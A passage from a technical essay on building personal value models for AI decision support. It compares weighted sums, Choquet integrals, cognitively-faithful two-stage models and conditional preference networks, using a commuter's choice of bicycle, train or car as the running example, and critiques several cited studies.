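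That is encouraging for a personal value model, because people can often state such connections more easily than they can give numbers. But the test supplied the correct graph, while a real system would have to get it from the person, and a missing reason could distort the other weights.

Accuracy also stayed above 90% when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one. Random errors like these tend to cancel out, unlike the repeated error of a person who always forgets about running costs. Alcaraz and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human judgements.

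### When people decide by rules of thumb

All these methods combine weights, but people often take shortcuts. A commuter might rule out anything that arrives after nine and then take the cheapest option left. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, some people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, while others counted how many facts favoured each patient. A model that gives each dependent the same weight would misdescribe how the first group decides, even if it predicted most of their choices.

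Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, reply with a model that has such rules built in. It works in two stages:

1. It edits each feature separately. It can ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or make each extra unit count for less than the one before. The editing can also depend on another feature.
2. It adds up the edited features for each option and turns the difference into a choice, for instance with the logistic formula.

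The model learns the editing rules from one person's choices. The standard model, ordinary logistic regression, is the special case in which every rule is a straight line and the second stage is logistic.

This structure follows from a few conditions on choice. For example, the order in which the options appear must make no difference, and the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the probability of choosing A over C. These conditions are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but people sometimes violate them too.

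The tests used kidney decisions from 55 real people, with more than 300 usable choices per person on average, and from five simulated deciders with 1,000 choices each. The software learned a separate model for each person from 70% of their choices and predicted the rest. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
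| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than logistic regression, but it described their preferences in more detail. For one participant, it found that going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and that the years of life a transplant would add mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns, though it predicted this participant's choices almost as accurately (76%, compared with 78% for the two-stage model).

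It is unclear whether the description matches how the participant thinks. Most features had only three levels, so a threshold and a straight line could differ only at the middle level, and the data could do little to distinguish them. The larger gain on simulated deciders is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers programmed those deciders with rules of thumb, most of which the model can represent. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to study whether users understand and trust the learned models.

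The two-stage model also keeps more of the weighted sum than the objection might suggest. Its editing rules do the same job as the commuter's impact scales, which don't have to be linear. If the commuter treats every arrival after nine as equally bad, the punctuality scale can have a step at nine without changing the rest of the model.

Counting advantages is different, because no set of scores can reproduce it. Suppose three journeys rank as follows:

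| | Health | Punctuality | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Journey B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Journey C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Someone who counts advantages prefers journey A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two values to one. Giving each journey a single score can't reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. The two-stage model beat the methods it was compared with for four of the five simulated deciders, and the exception was the one that used this rule. If a commuter's choices form a cycle like this, the system should ask how they are deciding before fitting more weights.

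## Combining the weights into an evaluation of each option

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use only weighted sums like the commuter's because these are simple and easy to interpret. That is a good reason to start with one, but whether a sum matches how a particular person judges whole options depends on how that person's values interact.

### When adding is the right rule

When outcomes are certain and there are at least three values, a sum of scores, one for each value, can reproduce a person's ranking of options only if their preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence. This means that, for any group of values, the person's ranking of options that differ only within that group stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the other values. Under mild technical conditions, mutual preferential independence also guarantees that such a sum exists.

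Suppose the commuter enjoys exercise only on journeys that reliably get them to work on time. They compare a free journey without exercise with an €8 journey that includes 40 minutes of it. They choose the €8 journey if both always arrive by nine, but the free one if both are late half the time. In a weighted sum, equal punctuality adds the same amount to both scores, so changing it equally for both journeys can't reverse their order. No weights fit both choices, even though the commuter always prefers more exercise, more punctuality and lower costs when nothing else changes.

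Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* gives everyday examples of the same failure. Many people want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Someone who likes pizza better than steak may still want steak tomorrow if they are having pizza today. Many decision analysts reply that the list of attributes is at fault, and that if someone cares about variety, variety should be on the list. Adding the missing attribute is often the best remedy for a personal value model too, but an attribute such as "wine that suits the food" is still an interaction between wine and food, and someone has to score every combination.

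Even when a suitable sum exists, a system may find the wrong one. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, imagine someone who values a life at its quality times the square root of its length, with annual consumption as a further factor, held constant here. These preferences pass the first test because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if an analyst asks about quality and length separately, the person will naturally rate quality directly and length by its square root, and the analyst will add those ratings instead of their logarithms.

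Suppose a person values a life at its quality times the square root of its length, with quality running from 0.2 to 1 and length from 1 to 49 years. Swing weights measured from the worst case are 0.4 for quality and 0.6 for length. A weighted sum then gives a score of 0.5 to 36 years at quality 0.2, and 0.4 to nine years at quality 0.6. By the person's own formula, the two lives are worth 1.2 and 1.8, so the model recommends the life the person values less.

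Separate ratings are safe only with a further condition, difference independence. It requires an improvement on one value to be equally large whatever the levels of the others. In the example, better health is worth more in a longer life. Smith and Dyer recommend checking both conditions, and a system could do so with two questions to the commuter:

- Would you still pay €4 a day for ten more punctual trips in every 100 if the journey gave you no exercise?
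- Is going from no exercise to 40 minutes as big an improvement on a journey that is often late as on one that is always on time?

### Choices that involve risk

When outcomes are uncertain, using a sum requires additive independence, which *CP-nets* (2011) describes as "a very strong property". Additive independence means the person cares only about the chances of each outcome on each value separately, not about which outcomes occur together.

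*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) shows how additive independence can fail. Someone assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. One gamble gives each of the four outcomes a 25% chance, for an average utility of 2. Another gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither, for an average of 2.5. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so under additive independence the person would be indifferent between them. This person prefers the second because health and wealth together are worth more to them than the sum of their separate values.

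Suppose one route gives a commuter both full exercise and a punctual arrival on half of all mornings, and neither on the rest. Another route gives exactly one of the two every morning, each half the time. With the usual weights, both routes average 0.36 on these two values, but a commuter who hates mornings with neither would take the second.

Bacchus and Grove recommend a weaker condition that can be read off a graph. This graph has lines instead of arrows, and a line joins two values that interact. If every path between two values passes through a third, the two contribute independently once the third is fixed. If the commuter's only line joins health and punctuality, the score has the form

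f(health, punctuality) + g(money) + h(emissions)

The system then has to ask about combinations of health and punctuality, but it can treat money and emissions separately.

### Weights along the paths of a graph

The system finds a part's overall weight by multiplying its share of a value by that value's weight. In a graph with several levels, it multiplies the weights along each path. If health has a weight of 0.32, with exercise making up 0.75 of it and clean air 0.25, then exercise has an overall weight of 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.24 and clean air has 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, which add up to health's 0.32.

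Multiplying weights down the graph works only if the weights directly below each node are shares that add up to 1, which the importance ratings in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies are not. For example, if health is rated 0.8 and the two nodes below it, exercise and clean air, are rated 0.9 and 0.7, multiplying gives exercise 0.72 and clean air 0.56. These add up to 1.28, so health would count for more than its own rating of 0.8. Dividing the ratings of exercise and clean air by their sum before multiplying would prevent this.

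A node with two parents gets a weight through each, and the two are added. Suppose clean air also accounts for half the weight of low emissions. It gets 0.08 through health and 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 through emissions, for a total of 0.14. This total is correct if the commuter has two reasons to care, such as their own lungs and their neighbours'. If they were thinking of their own lungs both times, the model counts one concern twice.

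The graph looks the same in both cases, so the system has to ask the person. It could use a swing question about the node itself, such as how much going from the dirtiest air to the cleanest matters compared with going from €8 a day to free travel, which has a weight of 0.16. An answer of "nearly as much" supports a weight of 0.14, and "half as much" supports 0.08. In the second case, the designer should remove the arrow from low emissions and divide its share among that value's other parts.

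### Worst impacts and minimum levels

Other rules can rank the same impacts differently. The table shows four of them, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Bicycle | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | **0.76** | 0.576 | 0.40 |
| Worst impact | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Weighted sum with a minimum punctuality of 0.5 | Ruled out | **0.576** | 0.40 |
| Choquet integral | **0.58** | 0.546 | 0.10 |

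Judging each vehicle by its worst impact favors the train, which has no bad results. This method suits someone who wants to avoid any serious drawback, but it ignores the importance weights, so a bad result on emissions counts as much as one on punctuality.

The rule also depends on where each scale begins. The commuter's punctuality scale runs from 50% of trips on time to 100%, so the bicycle's 0.4 means 70%. If the scale began at 0%, the bicycle would get 0.7 for punctuality and the train 0.8. The bicycle's worst impact would then be 0.7 and the train's would still be 0.5, so the bicycle would win even though the journeys hadn't changed. A weighted sum would keep its ranking if the system adjusted the weight on punctuality to the wider range.

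A minimum level removes options before the system adds anything up. A minimum of 0.5 for punctuality, or 75% of trips on time, removes the bicycle, and the train beats the car. *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* (Zurek and Mokkas, 2021) builds goals from such minimums. In its example, a thirsty man in a bar wants enough happiness and enough frugality. Staying thirsty gives him too little happiness and buying two beers is not frugal enough, so he has one. The paper also allows a goal that maximises one value while keeping the others above their minimums.

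Minimums make sense when crossing a threshold has a serious consequence, such as an employer firing people for being late on more than a quarter of days. Without such a threshold, a minimum can let a tiny difference in one score decide the outcome. For example, a bicycle with a punctuality of 0.50 wins with an overall score of 0.80, but would be excluded if its punctuality were 0.49. The system also needs a fallback for days when no option qualifies.

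### The Choquet integral

A Choquet integral can reward balance while still counting impacts other than the worst one. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, motivate it with an example of three options and two values. One option scores 0.4 on both values, and each of the others scores 1 on one value and 0 on the other. Someone likes the balanced option best and has no preference between the other two. A weighted sum can't represent these preferences, because the other two options tie only if both weights are 0.5, which gives each of them 0.5 and the balanced option 0.4.

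Their solution weights groups of values as well as single values. If each value alone has weight 0.3 and the pair has weight 1, the balanced option scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the others score 0.3. An option with 0.2 on one value and 0.8 on the other scores 0.38, which is 0.2 × 1 for the part both values share plus 0.6 × 0.3 for the rest.

The general formula extends this to any number of values. With an option's impacts sorted from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and x₀ = 0:

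score = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × weight of the group of values ranked i to n

A full set of group weights grows exponentially. As *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) explains, designers therefore usually limit interactions to groups of two or three values. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) uses the version for pairs:

score = Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ min(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ cᵢⱼ max(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The a terms add to an option's score for each value on its own. A b term adds to the score only to the extent that both impacts in a pair are high, while a c term adds to it if either impact is high. No coefficient is negative, and they add up to 1.

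Suppose health and punctuality have an interaction b of 0.6, and the a terms are 0.02 for health, 0.10 for punctuality, 0.16 for money and 0.12 for emissions. The bicycle scores

0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.58

The train scores 0.546 and the car 0.10, so the bicycle's lead over the train shrinks from 0.184 to 0.034. The values' overall importance stays the same. In this model, a value's importance is its own term plus half of its interactions, so health is still 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 and punctuality 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. If those totals stay fixed, b can't exceed 0.64, and the bicycle still wins at that limit.

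These numbers also fit the commuter who enjoys exercise only on punctual journeys. On a journey that is late half the time, full exercise adds 0.02 and free travel adds 0.16. On a journey that is always on time, full exercise adds 0.62.

The rule assumes that the impact scales are commensurate, so that 0.4 on punctuality is as satisfactory as 0.4 on health. A weighted sum doesn't need this assumption, but taking the smaller of two impacts is meaningless without it. Grabisch and Labreuche fix each scale with two levels that mean the same thing for every value, such as "unacceptable" and "fully satisfactory". They then ask how attractive an option would be if it were fully satisfactory on one group of values and unacceptable on the rest. The commuter could use that question to check the numbers above, which give almost no value to a journey with full exercise and no other benefit.

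The interactions could instead come from Schwartz's psychological theory of values, as in a proposal that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe. The system would then need to ask the person fewer questions, but the theory describes how values relate in people generally, so the person should be able to correct the interactions taken from it.

### Values that count for less once served

All of these rules treat each choice as if it were the first. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, designed agents that keep track of what has already happened. Their example is a care assistant that picks meals for an older person. Each value has a target and a current level of satisfaction, which fades over time. The agent chooses the plan that leaves the smallest total of

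salience × (target − current level)²

where salience is how much the value matters in the situation, and a value at or above its target adds nothing. Squaring makes large shortfalls urgent. Ten more points of health reduce the total by 1,100 if the person is 60 points short, but only by 100 if they are 10 points short. After a week of healthy meals, the agent can therefore suggest cake.

The paper's main worked example doesn't follow the paper's formula. All four values are equally salient and have a target of 100, and their current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is pizza from a local restaurant. But the formula gives the pizza a total of about 9,521 and a frozen meal a lower total of 6,554, so the frozen meal should be the best choice. It is better than the pizza on all three values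 that are below target, and desire is already above its target.

The idea is still useful because it accounts for a taste for variety, which an ordinary sum can't. It suits values such as exercise and enjoyment, which a person can have enough of for now, but not honesty, because a week of telling the truth doesn't make a later lie more acceptable. A personal model should therefore record which values can be temporarily satisfied.

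Zurek and Mokkas also let a value's weight depend on its level, though not on its history. In their example, a phone user hardly thinks about the battery until it runs low. They express how far an option promotes a value as a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. After adjusting each level by a weight function, they combine two levels a and b as

a + b − ab

and then combine the result with the next level. Staying at home to work promotes productivity at 0.5 and saving money at 0.4, for a total of 0.7. A party promotes fun at 0.6 and friendship at 0.4, for a total of 0.76, so the agent goes to the party.

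The total never reaches 1, however many values an option serves. The rule also favours one strong effect over two moderate ones, since 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.91 while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.75. Judging by the worst impact would favour the two moderate effects instead. If we use the commuter's weighted impacts in place of the adjusted levels, the bicycle scores about 0.58, the train 0.47 and the car 0.40, the same order as the weighted sum. A bigger limitation is that the scale can't represent harm, since its lowest score, 0, means only that an option doesn't promote the value.

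### How far the weights can move

A sensitivity check shows how wrong a weight would have to be to change the advice. Let p be the weight on punctuality, and keep the other three weights in their usual proportions. The scores are:

- Bicycle: 1 − 0.6p
- Train: 0.56 + 0.04p
- Car: p

The bicycle scores highest when p is below 0.625, and the car does when p is above it. The train never scores highest. It comes closest at p = 0.625, where it scores 0.585 and the other two both score 0.625. The commuter's weight of 0.40 would have to rise by more than half to change the result, so a small error in it doesn't matter.

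Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations of weights that would put a different option first, though. If the commuter cared only about punctuality and emissions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the train would score highest at 0.68, followed by the bicycle at 0.64 and the car at 0.60.

The system should also check the impacts. With the usual weights, the bicycle would still beat the train by 0.60 to 0.576 if the bicycle's punctuality fell to 0, but it would lose if its impact on health fell below 0.425. The system should therefore next ask whether cycling is as healthy for this commuter as assumed, rather than exactly how often the bicycle is late.

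López-García, Criado and Such (2026), in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, reject fixed weights, arguing that they build in the bias of whoever chose them. Their method finds each option's lowest and highest score over a range of weights. Someone still has to choose the range, but a range is easier to defend than a single value for each weight.

The score ranges of two options can overlap even when one option always scores higher under the same weights. If the weight on emissions varies from 0 to 0.9, with the other weights kept in proportion, the bicycle scores between 0.73 and 0.97 and the train between 0.55 and 0.77, but the bicycle beats the train at every weight in that range. The system should therefore compare options under the same weights before reporting that the choice is close.

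### Values that may not share a scale

Some philosophers argue that the trouble goes deeper than uncertain weights, because certain values have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, bring this objection to AI. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. With a step known as the small-improvement argument, the case against a single score runs as follows:

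1. If every option has one score, then for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal.
2. The person in the example judges that neither option is better.
3. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one of them would make it better than the other.
4. Emigrating with an extra €100 a year is better than emigrating without it, but the person still doesn't think it better than staying.
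5. The options are therefore not equal, and no single score can represent the person's judgement.

Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. Ruth Chang, who also defends the argument, thinks such options can still be compared. She describes them as "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

A defender of single scores might say that a rational person wouldn't have such gaps, because others could exploit them. For example, the person might swap emigration with the extra €100 for staying, then swap staying for emigration without it, and so lose €100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete.

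Another reply accepts that neither option seems better but attributes this to vague weights. On this view, the person has only a rough idea of how much freedom matters compared with security, and €100 is too small to settle the comparison. This challenges the fourth premise, because the improved option might be better without the person being able to tell. The reply is hard to rule out, and it affects whether the system should ask more questions. More questions will help if the person is merely unsure, but if there is a real gap, they may produce an answer that the person didn't have before.

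A system can represent the gap without settling that dispute by storing a set of weightings. Each option then has a weighted sum for each weighting instead of a single score, and the system treats one option as better only if it scores higher under every weighting. Suppose staying scores 1 for freedom and 0 for security, emigrating scores 0 for freedom and 0.9 for security, and the person accepts any weight on freedom from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on security. Emigrating wins by 0.54 to 0.40 when freedom's weight is 0.4, and staying wins by 0.60 to 0.36 when it is 0.6, so the system treats neither as better. Raising emigration's security score to 0.95 improves its total under every weighting, but it still loses to staying when freedom's weight is 0.6, which reproduces the small-improvement pattern.

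The system can still give useful advice when it has a set of possible weights instead of exact ones. If the commuter accepts any punctuality weight from 0.55 to 0.70, neither the bicycle nor the car is better across the whole range, but the system can drop the train because it never comes first. Where even a range of numbers would be artificial, a CP-net can store only rankings.

A choice between two options doesn't show that the person judged one of them better, because they may have had to pick. This weakens the most practical reply, which is that people must choose anyway. The person in the example will either stay or go, and an observer can find weights that fit the decision. But if the system stores the pick as a precise weight, it will apply that weight to later choices and may steer the person towards a career or a country they never preferred.

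Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often trade off their values within a particular context. They propose modelling decisions in three stages: evaluate the options on each value, combine those evaluations as far as the person is willing to, and then decide, even if some pairs of options remain unranked. For the trip to work, where the commuter readily trades money against punctuality, the second stage can be a weighted sum. For the decision to emigrate, the system should show what each option offers and leave the ranking to the person.

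## Using conditional rankings where numbers cannot be justified

A commuter may know that they prefer the train to the bicycle when it snows, but not by how much. A conditional preference network (CP-net) can store this ranking without a number. Its nodes are variables that describe an outcome, such as the weather or the means of travel, so it records what someone prefers but not which values explain the preference.

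### Building a CP-net

For each variable, the system asks which other variables could change how the person ranks its settings. These are the variable's parents, and an arrow runs from each of them to the variable. The person then ranks the settings once for every combination of the parents' settings. Together, these rankings form the variable's conditional preference table. Suppose the commuter can leave at 8:00 or 8:30, likes to sleep in, and allows for delays in snow:

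| Variable | Parent | When | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | None | Always | Dry, snow |
| Means of travel | Weather | Dry | Bicycle, train, car |
| | | Snow | Train, car, bicycle |
| Departure | Weather | Dry | 8:30, 8:00 |
| | | Snow | 8:00, 8:30 |

An arrow in a preference graph shows that a ranking depends on another variable, not that one thing causes another. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) distinguishes preference graphs from causal graphs in this way.

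Every ranking assumes that all else is equal. "Bicycle over train when it's dry" compares two dry journeys with the same departure time. Brafman and Domshlak point out that people's general statements can also mean something stronger, for instance that any dry bicycle journey beats any dry train journey. The all-else-equal reading is the weakest, so using it is least likely to give the commuter's model a preference the commuter doesn't have.

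A worsening flip changes one variable to a setting that its table ranks lower and leaves the others unchanged. One outcome beats another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. For example, on a dry day, cycling at 8:30 beats taking the train at 8:00, because changing the bicycle to the train is a worsening flip, and so is then changing 8:30 to 8:00.

To find the best outcome, the system starts with the variables that have no parents and follows the arrows, giving each variable its top-ranked setting. If the forecast supplies the weather, the system keeps that setting and fills in the rest. It therefore chooses the bicycle at 8:30 on a dry day and the train at 8:00 in snow.

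Suppose the commuter must arrive by nine and the bicycle takes 45 minutes, which rules out cycling at 8:30. On a dry day, the best remaining options are the bicycle at 8:00 and the train at 8:30. Each is better on one variable and worse on the other, so no chain of worsening flips connects them, and the network leaves them unranked. The order is therefore partial, covering 12 of the 15 possible pairs of dry-day journeys. A pair may be unranked because nobody asked the commuter about it, or because they have no preference to report, as with the incommensurable options in the emigration example.

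### What is easy and what is hard to compute

If the arrows form no loop, the rankings never contradict one another, and finding the best outcome takes one pass through the variables. Comparing two given outcomes is harder, because the software has to search for a chain of flips in which a variable may have to change several times. *CP-nets* describes a row of five two-way variables, each the parent of the next, where the only chain between two particular outcomes has nine steps. In a row of 21 such variables, the chain has 121 steps.

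The comparison is manageable when each variable has two values and the network forms a tree. For loop-free networks in general it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that when loops are allowed, both the comparison and checking the network for contradictions are PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

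A personal model may never be large enough for this to matter. Ten variables with two values each give only 1,024 outcomes, and a computer can easily search them all.

If the system only has to display a list, it can use a faster method from *CP-nets*, which puts any set of options in an order that doesn't contradict the network. But the list also has to include unranked options, so if the train at 8:30 appeared above the bicycle at 8:00, the commuter could mistake the order for advice.

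### Adding importance

The commuter could settle the choice between those two journeys by saying that the means of travel matters more than the departure time, but a plain CP-net cannot represent that statement. Only its arrows set priorities, and people may not realise that they are setting priorities when they draw them.

In an example from *CP-nets*, someone prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and prefers white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. These three rankings put all four dinners in order: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. The network thus implies that the person would rather have fish soup with the wrong wine than vegetable soup with the right one, even though nobody asked them to compare those two dinners.

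This built-in priority causes trouble with facts such as the weather. Suppose the commuter is indifferent between dry weather and snow, all else equal. Cycling in dry weather then beats taking the train in dry weather, which is as good as taking the train in snow. Taking the train in snow beats cycling in snow, which is as good as cycling in dry weather. These preferences form a circle, so the table had to rank dry weather above snow.

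*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) extends CP-nets to TCP-nets by adding two kinds of link. One is an importance arrow. An arrow from means of travel to departure time means that any improvement in the means of travel outweighs any loss in departure time, if nothing else changes. The bicycle at 8:00 then ranks above the train at 8:30, and all six dry-day journeys can be ranked in a single order.

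The other new link represents importance that depends on circumstances, and its table shows which variable matters more in each case. In the paper's example, a smoker on a daytime flight with KLM cares more about a stop in Amsterdam than about business class. With British Airways, the smoker cares more about business class than about a stop at Heathrow.

Under this kind of importance, any improvement in the more important variable outweighs any loss in the less important one. If the commuter could also leave at 6:00, the arrow would imply that they would rather cycle at 6:00 than take the train at 8:30. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strong when variables have many settings, and suggest merging the two variables and ranking the combinations. But with three means of travel and six departure times, the commuter would have to rank 18 combinations for each kind of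 weather.

### Adding numbers to the network

Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, keep the arrows of a CP-net but replace the rankings with tables of numbers. The utility of an outcome is a sum with one term for each variable:

utility = Σ over variables of f(variable's setting, parents' settings)

On a dry day, the bicycle might get 5, the train 3 and the car 1, while leaving at 8:30 gets 1 and leaving at 8:00 gets 0. The weather's own number is the same for both journeys, so it can be left out. The bicycle at 8:00 then ranks higher, with a score of 5, than the train at 8:30, with a score of 4. Comparing two outcomes now takes only addition, and following the arrows still finds the best one.

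The numbers must also be consistent with the network's rankings. Improving a variable must add at least as many points as its children could lose as a result. Suppose that in snow the train gets 4, the car 3 and the bicycle 0, while leaving at 8:00 gets 2 and leaving at 8:30 gets 0. Driving at 8:00 gets 5 points from these tables in snow but only 1 on a dry day. Dry weather must therefore be worth at least 4 points more than snow, or the numbers would contradict the ranking of dry over snow.

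Some preferences don't fit any UCP-net. Suppose cycling has a utility of 9 early and 1 late, while taking the train has a utility of 2 early and 8 late. The better means of travel depends on the departure time, and the better departure time depends on the means of travel, so neither variable can be the parent. Merging the two into a single variable solves the problem.

A generalized additive network can also represent these preferences. Like Bacchus and Grove's graph, it has lines instead of arrows, and it adds values from tables that may share variables. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, the value of a holiday is the sum of a value from a table for location and season and a value from another for facilities and season. The network can therefore represent someone who prefers a beach in summer and a city in winter. Comparing two outcomes is still easy, but finding the best one can take much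 longer than in a UCP-net, because one pass through the variables may not be enough.

Boutilier and colleagues also show how to make recommendations without exact numbers. Suppose the commuter would pay between €1 and €4 to cycle instead of taking the train, and between €0 and €2 for an extra half hour at home. Recommending the bicycle at 8:00 could cost them at most €1, if cycling is worth €1 and the half hour €2. Recommending the train at 8:30 could cost them up to €4, if cycling is worth €4 and the half hour nothing.

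If a possible loss of €1 is acceptable, the system recommends the bicycle without asking anything more. Otherwise it picks the question whose least helpful answer would still reduce the possible loss the most. Here, it could ask which of the two journeys the commuter prefers, and either answer would reduce the possible loss to zero.

### Separating facts from preferences

The weather was awkward in the CP-net because the commuter doesn't choose it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, designed an extension called a SEP-net that treats such facts separately. It has three kinds of variable:

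- **Scenario variables** are facts about the situation, such as snow. They have no parents and no ranking.
- **Evaluation variables** are estimates of what would happen, such as the risk of a fall. They can depend on scenario variables and on each other, and a function turns each estimate into a number from 0 to 1.
- **Preference variables** are what the person decides, such as the means of travel. They can depend on variables of any kind and have the same tables as in a CP-net.

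The system first fixes the facts, then calculates the estimates, and finally gives each preference variable its top-ranked setting. If it snowed, the commuter's estimated risk of a fall would be high, and the ranking for high risk would put the train first. A SEP-net never compares outcomes from different scenarios, so the commuter no longer has to rank the weather. A SEP-net with only preference variables is an ordinary CP-net.

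A scenario variable can also affect a preference directly, bypassing the estimates. Awad and colleagues compare this direct route to quick judgement by rules, and the route through the estimates to slower deliberation. The estimates are numbers, like Tielman and colleagues' contextual factors, but here they only determine which ranking applies.

### The queue-jumping study

Awad and colleagues tested SEP-nets on judgements about jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person imagined queuing at a deli, for a bathroom or at airport security. The study used 25 scenarios, such as a customer who wants to ask the cashier for a new spoon without waiting.

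Participants decided whether jumping the queue was acceptable in each scenario in their setting. They also estimated how it would affect the people involved, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone could do the same. A simple rule, such as allowing people to skip the queue unless they want its main service, could not explain the answers.

The estimate about everyone doing the same had the strongest link with the verdicts. The researchers take the links between estimates and verdicts as evidence that people reason about consequences and possible agreements before making an exception to a rule. The verdicts could also influence the estimates, since someone who already thinks a case is acceptable may report less harm.

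The researchers then had several models predict the verdicts from the scenario and the participant's own estimates. They trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, five times over. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a short summary of the work, report these averages:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
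| SEP-net using tables | 0.787 | 0.733 | 22 ms |
| XGBoost | 0.787 | 0.731 | 109 ms |
| SEP-net using support vector machines | 0.783 | 0.722 | 259 ms |
| Random forest | 0.765 | 0.712 | 303 ms |
| Group of neural networks | 0.717 | 0.662 | 182 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.712 | 0.649 | 6.2 s |

The F1 score reflects both false and missed predictions of "acceptable". According to the summary's abstract, the SEP-net outperforms standard machine learning methods, but its accuracy only equals that of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Its lead of 0.002 in F1 score is far smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between test rounds. The researchers also left the standard methods on their default settings and chose the SEP-net's arrows by analysing the collected answers before the test. The SEP-net's clearer advantages are faster training and a structure that people can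 read.

The models learned from pooled answers. For each estimate except the one of the benefit to the queue-jumper, the best SEP-net looks up what most participants with a similar estimate decided in that scenario. It then takes a majority vote across these results and breaks ties by location. Two people who make the same estimates therefore get the same prediction, even if one hates queue-jumping and the other doesn't mind it.

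The accuracy of 0.787 thus shows how well the model predicts typical judgements, given one person's view of the consequences. It does not show that a SEP-net can learn an individual's own rankings, because that would require training on one person's verdicts, and each participant gave only 6 to 12.

### Ranking options on each value

CP-nets and SEP-nets don't require a list of values, but a system that already has a tree of values can keep it and replace the numbers with rankings. Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia do this in *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making* (2023) because they think arbitrary numbers can bias a decision. In their example, a company compares three job recommendation systems on privacy, fairness and performance. The three systems are ranked on each criterion at the bottom of the tree, such as how many categories of personal data a system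 uses. Each higher node combines the rankings below it, by vote or by priority.

Copeland's rule is one suitable voting method. It compares options two at a time. The option that wins on more criteria gets a point, and a tie gives each option half a point. In the commuter's model, the bicycle beats both other vehicles on health, money and emissions, so it wins each comparison by three criteria to one.

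With priorities, the most important criteria determine the choice, and the others should only break ties. If punctuality has priority, the car is chosen. Punctuality must either have priority or only break ties, whereas a weighted sum can count it more heavily without letting it determine every choice.

Taheri and colleagues' formula for priorities doesn't break ties as intended. In one case, fairness comes first and privacy second. System 1 is best on fairness, and systems 2 and 3 tie behind it. System 3 is better than system 2 on privacy, so it should come second, but the paper reports a tie. The formula accepts an option as soon as it is at least as good on the top criteria, so the lower criteria never have any effect. They would break ties if the formula required an option to win strictly at some level and tie at every level above it.

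A person's choice can also be consistent with different priorities. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) gives an example based on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a car should save in a crash. Someone would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs. They may always put children first, or they may count people first and use the number of children to break ties. Asking whether they would save four adults and one child or two children would distinguish the two rules, because they give different answers.

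### What a ranking saves and what it costs

Using rankings can reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. A loop-free CP-net with ten two-valued variables, each with at most two parents, needs no more than 35 rankings to cover 1,024 outcomes. Using rankings also avoids assuming that the steps on a scale are meaningful. Brafman and Domshlak think rankings suit online shoppers and other casual users, who are unlikely to spend time giving numbers. The Government Analysis Function warns that people's ratings change more than their rankings when they are asked again, which is another reason to start with rankings.

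A CP-net needs more input from the person when a new option appears. For example, the commuter would have to rank an electric scooter against the other options for both dry weather and snow. The network can't predict those rankings because it doesn't store how much the commuter cares about health or emissions.

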